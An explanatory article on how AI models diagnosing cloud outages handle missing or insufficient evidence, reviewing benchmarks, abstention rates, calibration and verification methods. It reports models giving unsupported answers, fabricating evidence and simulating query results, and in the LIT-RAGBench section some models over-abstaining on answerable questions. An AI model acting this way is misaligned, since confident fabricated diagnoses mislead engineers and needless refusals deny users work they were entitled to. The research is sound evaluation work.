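### Relevant but not sufficient

Evidence is sufficient when the records together determine the answer. Suppose the shop's search returns the timeout logs, the latency metric, the old ticket and the runbook, but misses the change record. All four are relevant because they concern the right services and symptoms. But they fit an expired certificate, an exhausted connection pool or an overloaded server about equally well, so they aren't sufficient to identify the cause. The same records would be sufficient for an easier question, such as which service the checkout is waiting for.

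When relevant records don't contain the answer, models often construct one from them anyway. Leung and colleagues asked a model for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, which the documents didn't give. The model started from $150 million, added and subtracted figures for an acquisition, a financing round, an investment and a restructuring, and answered $85 million.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer to the question. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can use it during an outage, when nobody knows the cause. However, a false record can make a context sufficient, such as a new ticket that wrongly lists a certificate problem as the cause.

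Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs by hand, according to whether the context was enough to answer the question, then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of them when its instructions included a worked example and 87% when they didn't. These were general knowledge questions, so the model's labels are probably less accurate on diagnoses, where it's harder to say what a complete answer requires.

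### How often models answer anyway

The five models that Joren and colleagues tested on the 52 hand-labelled questions with insufficient context abstained on 50% to 73% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40% of these questions wrongly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 15%. With sufficient context, their error rates fell to 14%, 3% and 13% respectively.

On larger question sets, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training, and some of the questions needed only a yes or no, which a model could guess. Operators can't expect the same accuracy on questions about recent changes to their own systems, which training data is unlikely to cover.

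Those models date from 2024. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested newer ones on records of automated workflows run by AI agents. In each faulty workflow, one step selects the wrong ticket, document or order, a later step updates it, and a final check fails. The model has to name the step that made the wrong selection. To test abstention, they made pairs of workflows with different faulty steps and hid just enough data to make the two inputs identical. The input then doesn't support any single answer, and the instructions told the models to report insufficient evidence in such cases.

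No model named a single step when Zhu and Pu hid most of the data, but the models behaved very differently when the researchers hid as little as possible. The table shows how often each model gave an unsupported answer to these fuller inputs, and how often it abstained when the evidence was sufficient. The stricter prompt told the model to rule out the alternatives before answering.

| Model | Unsupported answers, normal → stricter prompt | Needless abstentions, normal → stricter prompt |
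|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% → 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% → 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

The models seem to abstain when the input looks empty and answer when it looks full, which is dangerous in operations, where there are always plenty of records. The workflows are synthetic, but the shop's records pose the same problem, since they include 40,000 log lines but no change record.

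In another test, Zhu and Pu removed only the information about what each step had selected. All five models still detected that something had failed, but none found the faulty step. In 98.1% of cases they named the later step that acted on the wrong selection, although they could have reported insufficient evidence. The equivalent mistake in the shop would be to name checkout as the faulty step.

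Some models abstain too much. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 was very good at declining questions its documents couldn't answer, but it also declined 25.9% of questions they could answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test without retrieval, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions even though the right answer was among the options. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised its abstention rate by only 11.1 points, still the largest increase among eight models. A model that abstains often may therefore be cautious in general without being good at detecting missing evidence.

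Telling a model to abstain is also a poor defence against false records. When *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, small models didn't reliably abstain. This is unsurprising because nothing in the altered passage shows that the new answer is wrong.

### Diagnosis from the first report

At the start of an outage, an engineer may have only a short description of the symptoms. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests what models can do with such a description. It uses 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, containing 911 causes and 832 fixes. The companies published these reports after the incidents ended, so Tran and colleagues cut the summaries down to what people knew at the start and removed sentences that gave away the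 cause or the fix. One shortened summary describes Gmail delivering messages late and rejecting some of them, but omits the configuration change that caused the problem.

The eight models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Tran and colleagues scored most of their answers by similarity to the published cause or fix. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has *l* words, the answer *a* and the reference *b*, then

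$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2l}{a+b}$$

Suppose the reference answer for the shop is "Checkout requests timed out due to a smaller connection pool" (10 words). The wrong answer "Checkout requests timed out due to an expired certificate" has 9 words and shares the first 6, so it scores 12/19, or 0.63. The right answer "Someone cut the connection pool from 200 to 20" also has 9 words but shares only "connection", "pool" and "to", so it scores 6/19, or 0.32.

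The same thing happened with a real incident in July 2022, when Google's customers couldn't attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model's answer was a fault in "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". This was wrong but scored highly because it repeated words such as "file upload" and followed the usual pattern of a symptom "due to" a cause. The symptom was already in the question, so a model can get much of the score by copying it.

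Scores differed little between the models on BERTScore, which compares word embeddings and so gives credit for paraphrases. For the highest-ranked cause, all eight models scored between 77.5 and 82.0 out of 100 on all five companies' systems.

Tran and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar past incidents with their causes and fixes. The table shows GPT-4.1's BERTScore with and without these examples.

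| System | Causes | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 81.7 → 82.4 | 78.4 → 80.8 |
| Google Cloud | 81.0 → 81.1 | 77.6 → 79.6 |
| GitHub | 79.8 → 80.9 | 76.9 → 80.3 |

These gains are small, and ROUGE-L for causes on Google Cloud fell from 14.4 to 12.3. The scores with examples cover only 30% of the reports, while the scores without examples seem to cover all of them, so some of the difference may come from which incidents were scored. Scores for fixes improved more than scores for causes, perhaps partly because fixes follow set phrases, such as rolling back a change, which a model can copy from the examples.

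Because of these weaknesses, Tran and colleagues also checked answers by hand for 25 incidents from each system, using three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1).

| Result | Causes | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 (26.4%) | 97 (25.9%) |
| Wrong | 260 | 272 |
| Declined to answer | 16 | 6 |
| All | 375 | 375 |

Only 7 of the correct causes and 8 of the correct fixes matched the published ones precisely, and nearly all the others lacked details. In most cases the text probably didn't contain enough information to determine the cause, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the models are bad at diagnosis. It's more worrying that the models declined to answer only 22 times out of 750, though the requirement to make ten predictions for each incident may have discouraged them from declining.

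Models do much better when the answer is in the text. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, had six models extract facts such as the service name and start time from complete reports. Accuracy was between 75% and 95%, depending on the provider. Extracting a start time is easier than finding a cause, but the result suggests the models could read incident reports well enough. Benchmarks based on telemetry need a similar check. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* audits an agent's failures on OpenRCA, looking for cases where a chain of evidence existed but the agent didn't follow it.

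### What it costs to withhold an answer

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100 incidents. In 60, it has enough evidence and names the right cause 90% of the time. In the other 40, it lacks enough evidence and names the right cause 20% of the time. If it always answers, it gets 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2 = 62 right.

A perfect detector would withhold all 40 answers that lack enough evidence. A more realistic one might withhold 30 of those 40 and, by mistake, 6 of the 60 that have enough. The assistant then gives 64 answers, 54 with enough evidence and 10 without. On average, 54 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 = 50.6 of them are right.

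| Policy | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 62 | 38 | 62% |
| Perfect detector | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Imperfect detector | 64 | 50.6 | 13.4 | 79% |

The imperfect detector prevents 24.6 wrong answers but loses 11.4 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Let a right answer count as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −*c*. Answering everything scores 62 − 38*c*, and using the imperfect detector scores 50.6 − 13.4*c*, which is higher when *c* is above 0.46. A detector like this is therefore useful even if a wrong diagnosis does half as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong diagnosis that leads to a restart during customers' payments probably does much more harm than that.

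The same scoring gives a rule for a single answer. If the probability that it is right is *p*, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer costs 5 points, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 83% sure.

Stating the penalty in the prompt may not make a model follow this rule. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models with penalties for wrong answers. DeepSeek-Reasoner, the only model whose reasoning was visible, often expressed doubt while reasoning but rarely abstained. A separate program can apply the threshold more reliably, but it needs a good estimate of *p*.

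### Estimating confidence

The simplest way to estimate whether an answer is right is to ask the model to rate its confidence in it. Joren and colleagues combined this rating with a second model's judgement of whether the context was sufficient. A small statistical model used the rating and the judgement to predict which answers were wrong, and the system withheld the riskiest ones. They didn't use the sufficiency judgement alone because that would have discarded many right answers.

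Combining the judgement of sufficiency with the model's own confidence raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over using confidence alone, for the same number of answers. With Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was a little over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 2 27B showed no gain on a harder dataset, where it was right only 18.4% of the time.

Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from the harder set, changing the target answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions with insufficient context. The model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on the original answers had eliminated abstention, so the 400 changed answers restored only a little of it.

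An early method for incident diagnosis also scored the evidence separately from the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, estimated confidence in causes that other models had proposed for cloud incidents. It works as follows:

1. A search finds about 15 similar past incidents with known causes.
2. GPT-4 writes several short analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one, and votes yes or no after each. The share of yes votes is the evidence score.
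3. GPT-4 rates the proposed cause several times against the same past incidents.
4. A program converts the two scores into a confidence, using 2,000 other incidents to see how often causes with similar scores were right.

A confidence estimate is calibrated if causes with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. To measure the error, Zhang and colleagues sorted *n* causes into groups by confidence and compared each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

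$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\rvert$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of causes in group *m*. Suppose 60 causes have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.3 and 12 (30%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

For causes proposed by GPT-4, the rating from step 3 alone had an error of 0.261. Adding the evidence score lowered it to 0.118, and the conversion in step 4 lowered it to 0.082. These figures are less certain because GPT-4 also labeled the causes as correct or incorrect. But people checked the causes that were given a confidence above 80% and found 86% of them clearly similar to the true cause.

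Good calibration doesn't guarantee that an estimate is useful. GPT-4's causes were right 43.4% of the time, so a program that gave every cause a confidence of 43.4% would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help anyone decide which causes to trust. The method also treats past incidents as the evidence, so several old tickets about expired certificates could give the shop a high evidence score and high confidence in the wrong cause.

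*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. A program sets the agent's confidence label using fixed rules, because the model's own confidence varied between runs of the same incident. The rules use the share of queries that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as runbooks and past incidents, that matched the alert. If every query succeeds and at least two other sources match, the label is "Very High".

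The shop's certificate diagnosis could get that label, because the queries for logs and metrics would succeed and both the runbook and the old ticket would match. The label measures how well the agent collected the evidence it looked for, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that the diagnosis is right. Of six engineers who saw ARGUS's reports, two found the label useful and three ignored it or considered it harmful. One warned that high confidence early in an incident could send a team in the wrong direction.

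### Limits with a guarantee

Conformal methods turn any confidence score into a limit on errors. Leung and colleagues list conformal abstention among the remedies for models that answer when they shouldn't. In one simple version, a team runs its assistant on *n* closed incidents with known causes. For each possible confidence threshold *t*, it counts the wrong answers *w*(*t*) that the assistant would still have given. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

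$$\frac{w(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The chance of a wrong answer to the next incident is then at most α, averaged over the possible samples of closed incidents. With 199 closed incidents and a limit of 10%, the team can accept up to 19 wrong answers, because (19 + 1)/200 = 0.10. The imperfect detector above, which lets through 13.4 wrong answers per 100 incidents, would have to withhold more answers to meet this limit.

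The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all incidents, including those where the assistant abstained. An assistant that never answers would therefore pass, so the team also has to check how many useful answers the assistant still gives. The method also assumes that future incidents resemble past ones. A major release that brings new kinds of fault would break this assumption, and the team would need new incidents to set the threshold again.

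### Asking for the missing record

An abstention is much more useful if it names the missing record, because the engineer can then look for it or an agent can query for it directly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that missing information is harder to notice than an ambiguous question. The competing meanings of an ambiguous question are present in its wording, but nothing in the shop's alert shows that a change record is missing.

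*PSEBench* (2026) measured whether models ask for missing facts when they assess reports of harm to patients. In 1,362 cases with a fact missing, GPT-5.5 and most of the Claude and Gemini models asked about one question per case. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-nano often asked nothing. Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in most cases but rarely identified the missing fact, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well a model identifies what is missing.

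Just telling a model to ask questions can make it perform worse. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), which is about technical troubleshooting, cites a medical study where this happened. It also describes methods that choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose the shop's assistant rates an expired certificate and a changed setting as equally likely causes. More timeout logs wouldn't help, because they would look the same in both cases. A list of recent changes would nearly settle which one it is, so the assistant should ask for that.

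Fixed rules can also make an agent keep looking for evidence. When Senja and colleagues' agent submits a diagnosis, a program checks whether the agent has gathered the minimum evidence for that type of alert. For a container that keeps crashing, for example, the agent must have retrieved the container's state and logs. If anything is missing, the program rejects the diagnosis, lists the missing evidence and has the agent continue investigating. The shop could require a search for recent changes before its assistant explains any rise in latency.

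When a background source, such as the runbooks, has no match for the alert, the agent's prompt still includes that source's heading, with "(none available)" underneath. This tells the model that the program searched and found nothing. An assistant should also distinguish an empty result from a failed query, because "no changes in the last hour" is evidence about the cause, unlike "access denied".

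In a test with ten planted faults, the agent named the right cause every time, although 7 of its 82 queries failed. But the rules can require only the kinds of evidence that someone has thought of and connected to the agent. One engineer described a real incident in which the agent correctly reported that a software image was unavailable. A clean-up policy in Amazon's cloud had deleted the image, but the agent had no access to Amazon's records, and its report did not show that gap.

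A list of the sources an agent can't reach would help in such cases. If the shop's assistant had no access to change records, a useful answer would be "Payment-gw is timing out, but these records don't show why. I can't see configuration changes, so it's worth checking what changed between 13:05 and 14:05."

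## Reasoning errors after the right evidence has been found

A model can have every record it needs and still name the wrong cause. Suppose the shop's assistant can now read change records, and its searches return the timeout logs, the latency metric, a slow trace, CHG-20817 and payment-gw's warning that all 20 connections are in use. It might answer: "Checkout is the root cause. It has logged 40,000 errors since 14:05, and its p99 latency has risen to 4 s. Payment-gw has logged no errors, so it is healthy."

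This answer would get a decent support score because its figures are right. But checkout logged those errors because it was waiting for payment-gw. Payment-gw logged none because the requests were still queueing there and nothing had failed. The model's input included the two lines that explain the incident, along with 40,000 that only report the symptom.

### A test of reasoning alone

Most tests of diagnosis also require the model to find the evidence, so a wrong answer may come from a poor search. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, removed that part of the task. They used 152 faults from MicroSS, an application with 24 components and 5 types of fault, and 148 from OpenRCA's online market, with 60 components and 15 types. Programs turned the telemetry for each fault into a list of alerts:

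- Drain grouped the log messages into templates. The program kept errors and rare messages, and reduced each frequent template to its first message.
- A metric raised an alert when it was more than three standard deviations above or below its average, and the alert gave the direction.
- An outlier detector flagged calls between services with unusual response times or status codes.

The team also built a graph of each system by hand from its documentation and configuration files. The links showed which components call each other and which machine each component runs on.

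Six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, worked from these alerts in up to three ways. In the first, the model received the whole graph as text and answered in a single call. In the second, known as ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling simple tools, such as one that lists a component's neighbours. In the third, plan-and-execute, it wrote a plan and revised it after each step. A version of DeepSeek-R1 couldn't call tools, so it used only the first method. Each answer had to rank three possible causes and give a location, a fault type and a path through the graph for each.

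The 48,000 runs include some with part of the alerts removed. The table compares the best results for the first-ranked cause with random guessing. The best result in each row may come from a different model or workflow.

| Right first time | MicroSS, best | MicroSS, random | Online market, best | Online market, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 36% | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Fault type | 42% | 20% | 10% | 7% |
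| Both | 31% | 2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

Even when the search was done for them, the models usually failed, and on the online market they were barely better than chance at naming the type of fault. Tools didn't reliably help. The best combined result on MicroSS came from a single call, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 hit an execution error in 87% of its plan-and-execute runs. All six models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

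Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, the models typically lost 7 to 15 points of accuracy in locating the fault. Without logs, they lost up to 13 points in identifying its type, probably because error messages often describe what went wrong.

Removing the trace alerts often improved the answers. The share of valid paths through the graph rose by up to 28 points, and combined accuracy by about 6. The alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models tended to follow the calls described in them and ignore other links, such as two services sharing a machine. This isn't a reason to withhold traces altogether, because the alerts only marked calls as slow or failed, whereas the shop's trace shows that a request spent 3,600 ms inside payment-gw.

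### Sixteen kinds of failure

Riddell and colleagues studied 170 transcripts of the models' reasoning and sorted the failures into 16 types. The table lists the types in three groups, with an invented example from the shop for each type.

| Group | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites a disk alert that isn't in the input |
| General | Wrong order of events | Blames a 14:20 cache refresh for timeouts that began at 14:05 |
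| General | Unsupported causal link | Blames a service that has no connection to checkout |
| General | Insufficient evidence | Diagnoses an expired certificate from timeouts alone |
| General | Anchoring | Settles on the certificate and never considers another cause |
| General | Invalid inference | Concludes from one failed payment that all of payment-gw is down |
| General | Contradiction | States that payment-gw has no warnings, then quotes one |
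| Diagnostic | Misread metric | Treats a fall in memory use as a sign of a memory leak |
| Diagnostic | Confusion of symptom and source | Blames checkout because checkout logged the timeouts |
| Diagnostic | Unjustified precision | Blames one payment-gw server when all are equally slow |
| Diagnostic | Arbitrary selection of evidence | Pursues one late alert and skips the earliest and most frequent |
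| Procedural | Failure to update | Still blames the certificate after a query shows that it is valid |
| Procedural | Simulated results | Assumes what a query would return and treats that as a fact |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Debates what an alert might mean instead of running a query |
| Procedural | Repetition | Writes the same plan several times and makes no progress |
| Procedural | Wrong arithmetic | Reports a 20% rise as 200% |

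GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 transcripts, and two of the researchers reviewed 30 of them. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone gives 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.92 means the annotators agreed on 96% of the labels. That is very high, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the figure compares the researchers with GPT-5 or with each other. The researchers were also reviewing labels that GPT-5 had already assigned, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled from scratch.

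The average transcript contained about five of the 16 failures. The most common were flaws in a single proposed cause, such as fabricated evidence, insufficient evidence or an unsupported causal link.

### Failures that accompany wrong answers

Four reasoning failures were associated with much lower accuracy: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary selection of evidence and failure to update. For each one, transcripts with the failure reached the right answer at least 15 percentage points less often than transcripts without it, and at most slightly more than half as often.

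This doesn't show that the failures caused the wrong answers. A hard incident may make a model both repeat itself and answer wrongly, and a weak model does both more often. GPT-5's instructions also mention the right answer as background, so it may have been more likely to flag failures in transcripts with wrong answers.

The counting method also matters. Confusing the symptom with its source and having insufficient evidence were both associated with more right answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to name three causes. A model that was sure of its first cause still had to name two more with weaker support, so its transcript counted as right because of the first cause and as flawed because of the third.

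To find out whether anchoring causes errors, researchers would have to prevent it and run the same incidents again.

### Whether stronger models make the same errors

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran RCA-agent, which has separate planning and coding models, on all 335 OpenRCA failures. They repeated this with each of five models, for 1,675 runs in total. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant metric, and the researchers checked its answers. They found 12 types of pitfall. The table lists the seven that concern the agent's reasoning and analysis.

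| Pitfall | All runs | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the data | 71% | 67–80% |
| Skipped a relevant metric or component | 64% | 54–74% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 40% | 34–45% |
| Wrote faulty code | 27% | 2–66% |
| Relied on one kind of telemetry | 27% | 12–39% |
| Analysed the wrong time window | 23% | 14–34% |
| Didn't check a finding against another source | 19% | 12–35% |

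Between them, the two models also wrote code that didn't match the instruction, repeated a failed step, and misunderstood what a result represented. The remaining two pitfalls were running out of memory and running out of steps.

The most common pitfalls occurred about equally often in all five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, which got 12.5% of cases fully right. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent's design causes these pitfalls. The runs can't establish that, because they all used the same design and the models may share a weakness.

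Two prompts, tested separately, failed to meaningfully improve Claude Sonnet 4's diagnoses. One required a hypothesis for each kind of metric, which made the agent look at metrics it had previously ignored, but it still misinterpreted them. The other described the common pitfalls, and the agent acknowledged these warnings in its reasoning but then made the same mistakes.

Changing what the two models passed to each other worked better. In the original design, the planner received only a summary of each result. When it also received the code and the full output, communication pitfalls fell by about 14 points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Runs also took 22% less time because they needed fewer steps. But out of 41 cases, the number of fully correct diagnoses rose only from 0 to 2 for GPT-5 mini and from 1 to 3 for Gemini, which could be due to chance.

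A later study, *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and agents. It analysed 5,000 runs on 500 failures planted in a train-booking system. The best agent with Qwen3.5-Plus named the right service in about 80% of cases. ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent, reached 79.2% with that model and 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two researchers then classified all of ThinkDepth.ai's failed runs by hand. The table gives numbers of runs, converted from their percentages, because the agent failed only half as often with Claude.

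| Error | Qwen, 104 failed runs | Claude, 50 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't check a relevant resource, such as memory | 66 | 17 |
| Confused the two sides of a call | 64 | 43 |
| Took silence for health | 46 | 15 |
| Kept an early theory despite contrary evidence | 36 | 14 |
| Blamed the service with the loudest symptoms | 34 | 21 |
| Reported a state outside the permitted list | 21 | 41 |

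The stronger model made fewer errors of nearly every kind, so reasoning errors aren't a fixed property of language models. Omissions fell by about three-quarters, but confusion between the two sides of a call fell by only a third and appeared in 43 of Claude's 50 failures. The same confusion occurs in the shop's example, where "timeout calling payment-gw" is a message from the caller about the service it called.

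Agents can show the same weakness even when their answers are right. Lu and colleagues asked each agent to draw the links along which the fault had spread. In ThinkDepth.ai's correct runs, the F1 score for these links was 0.66 with Qwen and 0.67 with Claude, so the better model found more root causes but was almost no better at tracing how the fault spread.

Bi and colleagues tested newer models, though they didn't classify the reasoning errors. When they replaced GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the agents queried the faulty component in only two to five more cases per hundred, but their accuracy rose by 14 to 18 points. So most of the gain came from better judging evidence that the weaker model had usually found too. Giving the same model more time to reason added only 2 to 4 points, because the agents mostly ran extra queries that didn't change their answers.

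The newer models still confuse faults at different levels of a system. In the 11 cases where a whole machine was at fault, the agents mentioned the right machine in 85–90% of runs but often named a program running on it as the cause. Codex ranked the machine first in 64% of these cases and the SQL agent in 53%.

### Checking each claim against its record

One remedy is to check an answer claim by claim before an engineer sees it. The instructions that Riddell and colleagues wrote for GPT-5 can serve as a procedure for this:

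1. Find the record behind each claim. If up to three searches find no match for the component, metric and time, treat the evidence as fabricated.
2. Check that the claim has the direction of the metric right.
3. Check whether the record comes from the component that failed or from one that noticed the failure.
4. Compare the times of the supposed cause and its effect.
5. Check that the system graph contains the links the explanation needs.
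6. Check that the evidence distinguishes this cause from others.

In the shop's wrong answer, the claim "Checkout has logged 40,000 errors" passes. "Checkout is the root cause" fails at the third step because all of those errors concern calls to payment-gw. "Payment-gw is healthy" also fails because its log contains the warning about the full pool.

The third step matters most for current models, and a program can do much of it. Traces record which service made each call, so the program can add "caller: checkout, called: payment-gw" to a timeout before the model reads it. Nobody has measured the label's effect, but it targets the error that Lu and colleagues found in most of Claude's failures.

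Lu and colleagues tested a broader set of checks, called DiagGuard. Its "Grounder" gives the agent an overview of the available data before the first query. Its "Verifier" has the agent review commonly skipped checks at the start and compare its draft answer with the evidence at the end. The table shows results for ThinkDepth.ai with ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro model on 400 incidents, averaged over five runs.

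| Set-up | Right service named first |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.5% |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% |
| With both | 52.5% |

On a second set of 57 incidents, DiagGuard raised the accuracy of all six agents, with both models, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to two incidents, and the largest was for mABC, which had been right on only 3.5% of incidents.

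DiagGuard did little to reduce misreading. Agents confused the two sides of a call in 11.8% of runs without it and 13.6% with it. It seems to help mainly by gathering evidence that agents would otherwise have skipped, which fits what Kim and colleagues found with their prompts.

### Checking times and paths by program

A program can reject many wrong causes without using a language model. The cause has to begin before the symptom, with some allowance ε for clock errors:

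$$t_{\text{cause}}\le t_{\text{symptom}}+\varepsilon$$

The system graph must also contain a path along which the fault could have spread. The table shows both tests, with a five-minute allowance, applied to four proposed causes, three of which are invented.

| Proposed cause | Early enough | Path to checkout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pool in payment-gw, 14:02 | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Cache refresh in payment-gw, 14:20 | No | Yes | Reject |
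| Payroll system restart, 14:01 | Yes | No | Reject |
| New logo on the checkout page, 13:40 | Yes | Yes | Keep |

The logo passes the tests because they can only rule out causes. The tests also shouldn't rank the remaining causes by time, since Gopal and Krishnan found that favouring the earliest anomaly made diagnoses worse.

A valid path is especially weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. On the online market, Llama 3.3 with ReAct gave at least one valid path in 73% of runs, but the three causes it proposed included the right location and fault type in only 1.7%. The graph also has to show which services share a machine, because if it contains only calls, the program will reject real faults that spread through shared hardware.

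### Keeping rival causes

A model that has anchored on one cause can count almost any record as support for it. Comparing two causes prevents this, because the comparison depends on how much better one of them predicts the evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(\text{pool}\mid E)}{P(\text{certificate}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{pool})}{P(\text{certificate})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{pool})}{P(E\mid\text{certificate})}$$

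Suppose the two causes start out equally likely. Both would produce timeouts, so the last fraction is about 1 and the odds stay even, whether the log holds 40 timeouts or 40,000. A single warning about the full pool can change the odds more than all the timeouts together. If it would appear in 90% of incidents with a pool that is too small and 2% of those with an expired certificate, it moves the odds to 45 to 1 in favor of the pool being too small.

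These probabilities are invented, and a model may estimate them poorly. But asking whether the record would look different if the other cause were true gives most of the benefit.

Riddell and colleagues recommend considering several causes early, but they didn't test this. The closest test is Kim and colleagues' hypothesis prompt, which failed. The prompt made the agent list more possibilities, but the agent then misread the evidence for them, so listing more possibilities isn't enough.

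### Repairing the faulty stage

When a diagnosis fails these checks, the agent could start again, but it would discard work that was sound. Wang, Liao and Wu (2026), in *STAR*, describe a way to repair only the part that went wrong:

1. The agent records its work in four stages: the evidence, the possible causes, the causal analysis and the final report.
2. An audit scores the result. It checks, among other things, that the evidence covers the start of the incident, that each possible cause has evidence, that causes come before effects and that every path exists in the graph.
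3. If the score is high enough, STAR accepts the diagnosis. If it is slightly too low, STAR corrects the stage with the worst problem and reruns the stages after it.
4. If the score is far too low, a model proposes several corrections for each stage. STAR tries them out by rerunning the later stages and auditing the new result.
5. STAR repairs the earliest stage at which a correction raises the score by a set margin.

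In the shop's case, the evidence might be complete but the list of possible causes might include only an overloaded checkout and an expired certificate. Because the true cause is missing from the list, rewriting the report wouldn't help, but adding "a fault inside payment-gw" to the list and rerunning the analysis might.

Wang, Liao and Wu tested STAR on a public collection of planted faults and on real incidents from an electric power company's project-management platform. The table shows how often two agents using GPT-5 ranked the right cause first, with and without STAR.

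| Agent | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| mABC | 37.2% → 56.2% | 38.7% → 58.2% |
| RCAgent | 23.8% → 48.7% | 26.6% → 50.1% |

These are large gains, and trying out corrections accounts for part of them. Without that step, mABC with STAR fell from 56.2% to 50.7% on the planted faults. The tests didn't isolate the checks on times and paths. Both agents were weak to begin with, and the weaker one gained more, so a good agent would probably gain less.

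The paper also reports that STAR repaired nearly all of the wrong diagnoses within three rounds, leaving 7.2% of mABC's uncorrected on the planted faults. That figure can't describe STAR's normal performance, because if STAR had repaired 92.8% of the 62.8% of diagnoses that mABC got wrong, the final accuracy would be about 95%, not 56.2%.

The likely explanation is that the repair test began with diagnoses already known to be wrong and continued until they were right. In an outage, STAR has to use its own audit score to determine whether a diagnosis needs repair and when to stop. It then made a net improvement in 19 of every 63 wrong diagnoses, or 30%. The audit therefore seems to be the weak point, since it must be either accepting many wrong diagnoses or approving wrong repairs.

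### Whether a checker shares the model's errors

A second model that checks the first model's answer may make the same mistake, such as identifying checkout as the source of a fault that began elsewhere. Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 incidents wrong, and its checker catches 80% of wrong answers when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. In that case, 8 wrong answers get through. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind 20 of the 40, it misses all 20 and catches 80% of the rest, so 24 get through.

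None of these studies measured the overlap directly, but some of the evidence supports the objection. According to *HPFA* (2026), methods that prompt a model to find errors in its own reasoning remain limited by its ability to verify. DiagGuard's results fit this, because its Verifier uses the same model as the agent and the misreadings remained. The Verifier alone still raised accuracy by 4.1 points, so a model can catch some of its own errors, such as a forgotten step.

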